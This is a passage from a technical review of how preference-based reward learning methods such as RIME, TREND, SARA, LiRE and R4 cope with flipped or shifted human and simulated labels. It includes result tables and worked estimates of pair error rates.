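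The symmetric loss is mean absolute error, which for two-way comparisons is equivalent to the sigmoid loss described earlier. On Button Press it recovered most of the lost performance without removing any labels, but on Walker it made almost no difference. So despite the theoretical guarantee for symmetric losses, it did not reliably improve the policy.

RIME instead screens each label against the reward network's prediction. A network usually learns broad patterns before it memorises individual errors, so a label to which it gives a very low probability is more likely to be wrong. RIME drops labels whose disagreement with the prediction exceeds a threshold that changes during training, and reverses a label if the network gives it a probability below one in a thousand. Before feedback begins, RIME also trains the network to predict an exploration bonus, so that early screening does not depend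 on a randomly initialised reward.

With 30 percent of labels flipped, doubling the number of comparisons also raised RIME's return on Walker from 493 to 741 and its success rate on Button Press from 38.8 to 80.0 percent. The extra labels help because their errors are independent. A faulty T-REX ranking instead produces labels that are consistent with one another, so RIME's screening would probably miss swapped demonstrations.

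Cheng and colleagues also tested the myopic and skip faults, along with raters who declare a tie when two returns are close. On Walker, PEBBLE scored 877 with a perfect rater, 763 with the myopic fault, 904 with the skip fault and 931 with ties. On Button Press, its success rate stayed at 99.8 percent or higher. The skip fault did no visible harm here, although it accompanied severe losses in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Continued feedback may be part of the reason, but the tasks and policy training also differ.

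In one test of RIME, five students with no robotics background compared clips of a hopper learning to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of their labels contradicted an expert-designed reward for the task. RIME still learned to perform consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the disagreements had been independent random errors, the 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four correct ones, by the lower estimate derived earlier. The students' disagreements were probably less damaging than random errors, and some may have reflected a different but reasonable idea of a good backflip.

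In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) flipped 20 to 40 percent of the comparison labels on three manipulation tasks but did not report the number of comparisons. TREND trains three reward networks at once. Each network picks the 60 percent of labels in a batch that best fit its predictions, and another network trains on them, so a network that has started to learn an error does not choose its own training data.

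On Hammer with 40 percent of the labels flipped, about 80 percent of the selected labels were correct. Out of every 100 labels, the method kept roughly 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. When each network selected labels for itself, the method still beat PEBBLE, but it did not beat the version in which networks exchanged their selections.

On Button Press with 40 percent of the comparisons flipped, PEBBLE failed completely. The three-network method succeeded in about 40 percent of attempts, and adding one expert demonstration raised this to about 90 percent. TREND uses expert demonstrations both to initialise the policy and to guide it throughout training, so the 90 percent result does not show how well a policy can learn from noisy comparisons alone.

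Huang and colleagues also replaced the simulated rater with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, which compared images of the robot opening a drawer and mislabeled 36.4 percent of the comparisons. TREND succeeded about 90 percent of the time, while an existing method without noise correction succeeded about 20 percent of the time, or 40 percent with one expert demonstration. On the other two tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong and both methods performed poorly.

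### Extra errors in human comparisons

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) tests a method called SARA on human comparisons with added errors. SARA discards the pairings and puts all preferred trajectories into one set and all rejected ones into another. It trains a network to find what distinguishes the sets, then rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred set as a whole. A few mislabelled trajectories have little influence if they look unlike the others in their set.

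The researchers had 100 to 500 labelled pairs per dataset and flipped 10, 20 or 40 percent of the labels that were not ties. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, a reward network trained with a Bradley-Terry loss. Both methods then trained policies on fixed datasets, without practice in the simulator. The table shows normalised scores averaged over eight runs. "Replay" datasets contain attempts from a policy's training, and "expert" datasets mix mediocre and expert attempts.

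| Dataset | Ranking loss, no added flips | Ranking loss, 20% | Ranking loss, 40% | SARA, no added flips | SARA, 20% | SARA, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 74.5 | 49.8 | 58.7 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 65.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 89.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 | 80.5 | 85.2 | 83.4 |
| Walker, replay | 74.4 | 71.7 | 61.5 | 78.2 | 76.3 | 68.3 |
| Walker, expert | 109.7 | 109.4 | 93.7 | 108.4 | 108.4 | 109.0 |
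| Kitchen, partial | 59.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 54.7 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 53.3 | 44.7 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 49.0 | 42.7 |

With the ranking loss, scores fell little on three of the six datasets at 20 percent noise and by up to a third on the others. Rajaram and colleagues report that competing methods lost up to 73 percent at this noise level, but that figure comes from a method that trains a policy directly from preferences.

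The total pair error rate is higher than the rate of added flips because people had already made some mistakes. If they had ranked 15 percent of the pairs wrong, adding 10, 20 and 40 percent flips would have raised the total to 22, 29 and 43 percent. The 15 percent is illustrative and corresponds to two independent raters disagreeing on about a quarter of pairs, a rate that Rajaram and colleagues cite from other work.

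The policy scores are also a poor measure of how accurate the learned reward remained. On the Walker expert dataset, the correlation between the rewards learned with the ranking loss and the true rewards fell from 0.50 with no added flips to −0.14 with 40 percent, yet the policy still scored 93.7. As discussed for the Atari games, training on a fixed dataset can protect a policy from a wrong reward. SARA's stable scores may partly be due to this protection, although at every noise level its rewards correlated better with the true rewards than those learned with the ranking loss.

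SARA's reward may limit extrapolation. It is highest for behaviour that resembles the preferred trajectories, so a policy may gain little reward by going beyond them. Rajaram and colleagues did not test this.

### Errors while building a ranked list

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiRE, which uses pairwise comparisons to build a ranked list, much like a T-REX ranking, and then trains on every pair in the list. The researchers collected new datasets instead of using the usual benchmark because policies can do well on that benchmark even with wrong rewards.

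LiRE inserts each new trajectory into a ranked list by binary search, comparing it first with the middle trajectory, then with the middle of the half where that answer places it, and so on. Choi and colleagues flipped each answer with a probability of up to 30 percent. The resulting share of misordered pairs differs from the flip probability because an early wrong answer can misorder more pairs than a late one.

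Placing a new trajectory in a correctly ordered list of 15 takes four comparisons. Suppose the new trajectory is better than all 15. If only the first answer is wrong, it lands just below the eighth and is misordered relative to eight others; if only the last is wrong, it is misordered relative to one. When 30 percent of answers are flipped, it is misordered relative to an average of 30 percent of the list, compared with about 16 percent for a trajectory that belongs in the middle. Mistakes already in the list would add to these figures.

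On two manipulation tasks, a button press and a lever pull, LiRE's success rate fell less steeply as noise increased than the success rate of a method trained on separate pairs. On the lever task, LiRE did better with 30 percent flips than the other method did with none. Choi and colleagues do not say how many comparisons this test used, though most of their experiments used 500.

The noise test supports ranked lists as a way to organise comparisons, but it does not directly measure how well T-REX's loss tolerates errors in those lists. Both methods in the test calculated preference probabilities from the ratio of predicted returns, without the usual exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula. This change made a large difference even when the labels were correct. With 500 comparisons, LiRE succeeded on the button task 67.2 percent of the time with the ratio and 12.9 percent with the exponential.

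### Moving ratings by one class

The highest noise rate in this group of studies is for ratings, in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). The paper introduced R4, which learns from trajectories that people have rated on a scale such as bad, neutral and good. R4 draws one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its rating.

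Kharyal and colleagues corrupted simulated ratings on Inverted Double Pendulum, where a cart balances two linked poles. They used four rating classes, picked a percentage of trajectories at random, and moved each one up or down a class with equal probability. With 80 percent of ratings moved, R4 performed about as well as an earlier rating method did with 10 percent moved. They do not report how many trajectories were rated or how they handled moves past the end of the scale.

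Moving 80 percent of ratings reverses far fewer than 80 percent of pairs. Two trajectories in neighbouring classes change order only if the lower one moves up and the higher one moves down, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. Trajectories two or more classes apart cannot change order. The figures in the table are for classes of equal size, and a rating stays unchanged if it would move off the scale.

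| True difference in rating | Share of pairs | Reversed | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 50% | 16% | 27% |
| Two classes | 33% | 0% | 16% |
| Three classes | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs from different classes | 100% | 8% | 19% |

If trajectories at the ends of the scale always move inwards instead, the share of reversed pairs rises to 13 percent. Excluding ties, 10 to 17 percent of pairs are in the wrong order. R4's 80 percent is therefore roughly equivalent to the 15 percent in the T-REX swap test and, as in that test, the errors affect only trajectories of similar quality.

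According to its theory, R4 can tolerate so many moved ratings because, when errors are random, the squared loss pulls each predicted rank towards the average rating the trajectory would receive. Under the table's assumptions, those averages are 0.4, 1, 2 and 2.6 for true classes 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the classes stay in the correct order. The order would be wrong if raters consistently gave bad trajectories higher ratings than good ones.

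Moving 10 percent of ratings reverses only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of pairs, so reversed pairs explain little of the earlier rating method's failure at that level. The method also pulls each trajectory's predicted return towards the middle of its rated class, so a moved rating can distort the reward without reversing any pair. Neither method uses T-REX's ranking loss, and the noise test did not include that loss as a baseline.

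R4 also worked with real ratings from eight people, who rated clips from Hopper, Reacher or both. Policies trained on 100 ratings from one person averaged 1,410 points on Hopper, compared with 724 for the earlier method. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, but Kharyal and colleagues do not report how many pairs these ratings put in the wrong order.

### Indirect evidence about the failure point

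None of these experiments reports when a policy stops beating the best demonstration, and in most of them the comparison would make little sense.

| Test | Highest corruption rate | Pair error rate | Behaviour the reward learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tien and colleagues | 10% flips | 10% | expert policy with varying amounts of noise |
| RIME | 30% flips | 30% | the learner's own attempts |
| TREND | 40% flips | 40% | the learner's own attempts, with expert demonstrations to guide the policy |
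| SARA | 40% flips added to human labels | unknown, about 43% if people were wrong on 15% | fixed datasets, some with expert attempts |
| LiRE | 30% flips during sorting | unknown, roughly 16 to 30% per insertion before earlier mistakes | fixed datasets from a learner's training |
| R4 | 80% of ratings moved | about 8 to 13% reversed | a learner's training |

In Tien and colleagues' data, the best trajectories came from an expert policy with no added noise, so even a policy trained on a perfect reward could do little better. In RIME, the learner keeps producing better attempts and receives feedback on them, so there is no fixed set of demonstrations to beat.

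The losses can still give a rough idea of where T-REX might fail. In the seven robot settings where T-REX beat its best demonstration with a correct ranking, it would have to lose 27 to 76 percent of its distance to fall to that demonstration's level. With 10 percent flips, PEBBLE lost 15 percent of its return on Walker and 7 percent of its success rate on Button Press. With 30 percent flips, it lost 51 to 80 percent on the four tasks in the table above.

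If T-REX lost the same proportions, it would keep its lead in all seven settings with 10 percent of comparisons flipped, but lose it in at least four with 30 percent flipped. This calculation assumes that distance, return and success rate are interchangeable. It also relies on results from a method that had at least 500 separate comparisons and kept receiving new ones, whereas the T-REX swap test used a single ranking of nine demonstrations.
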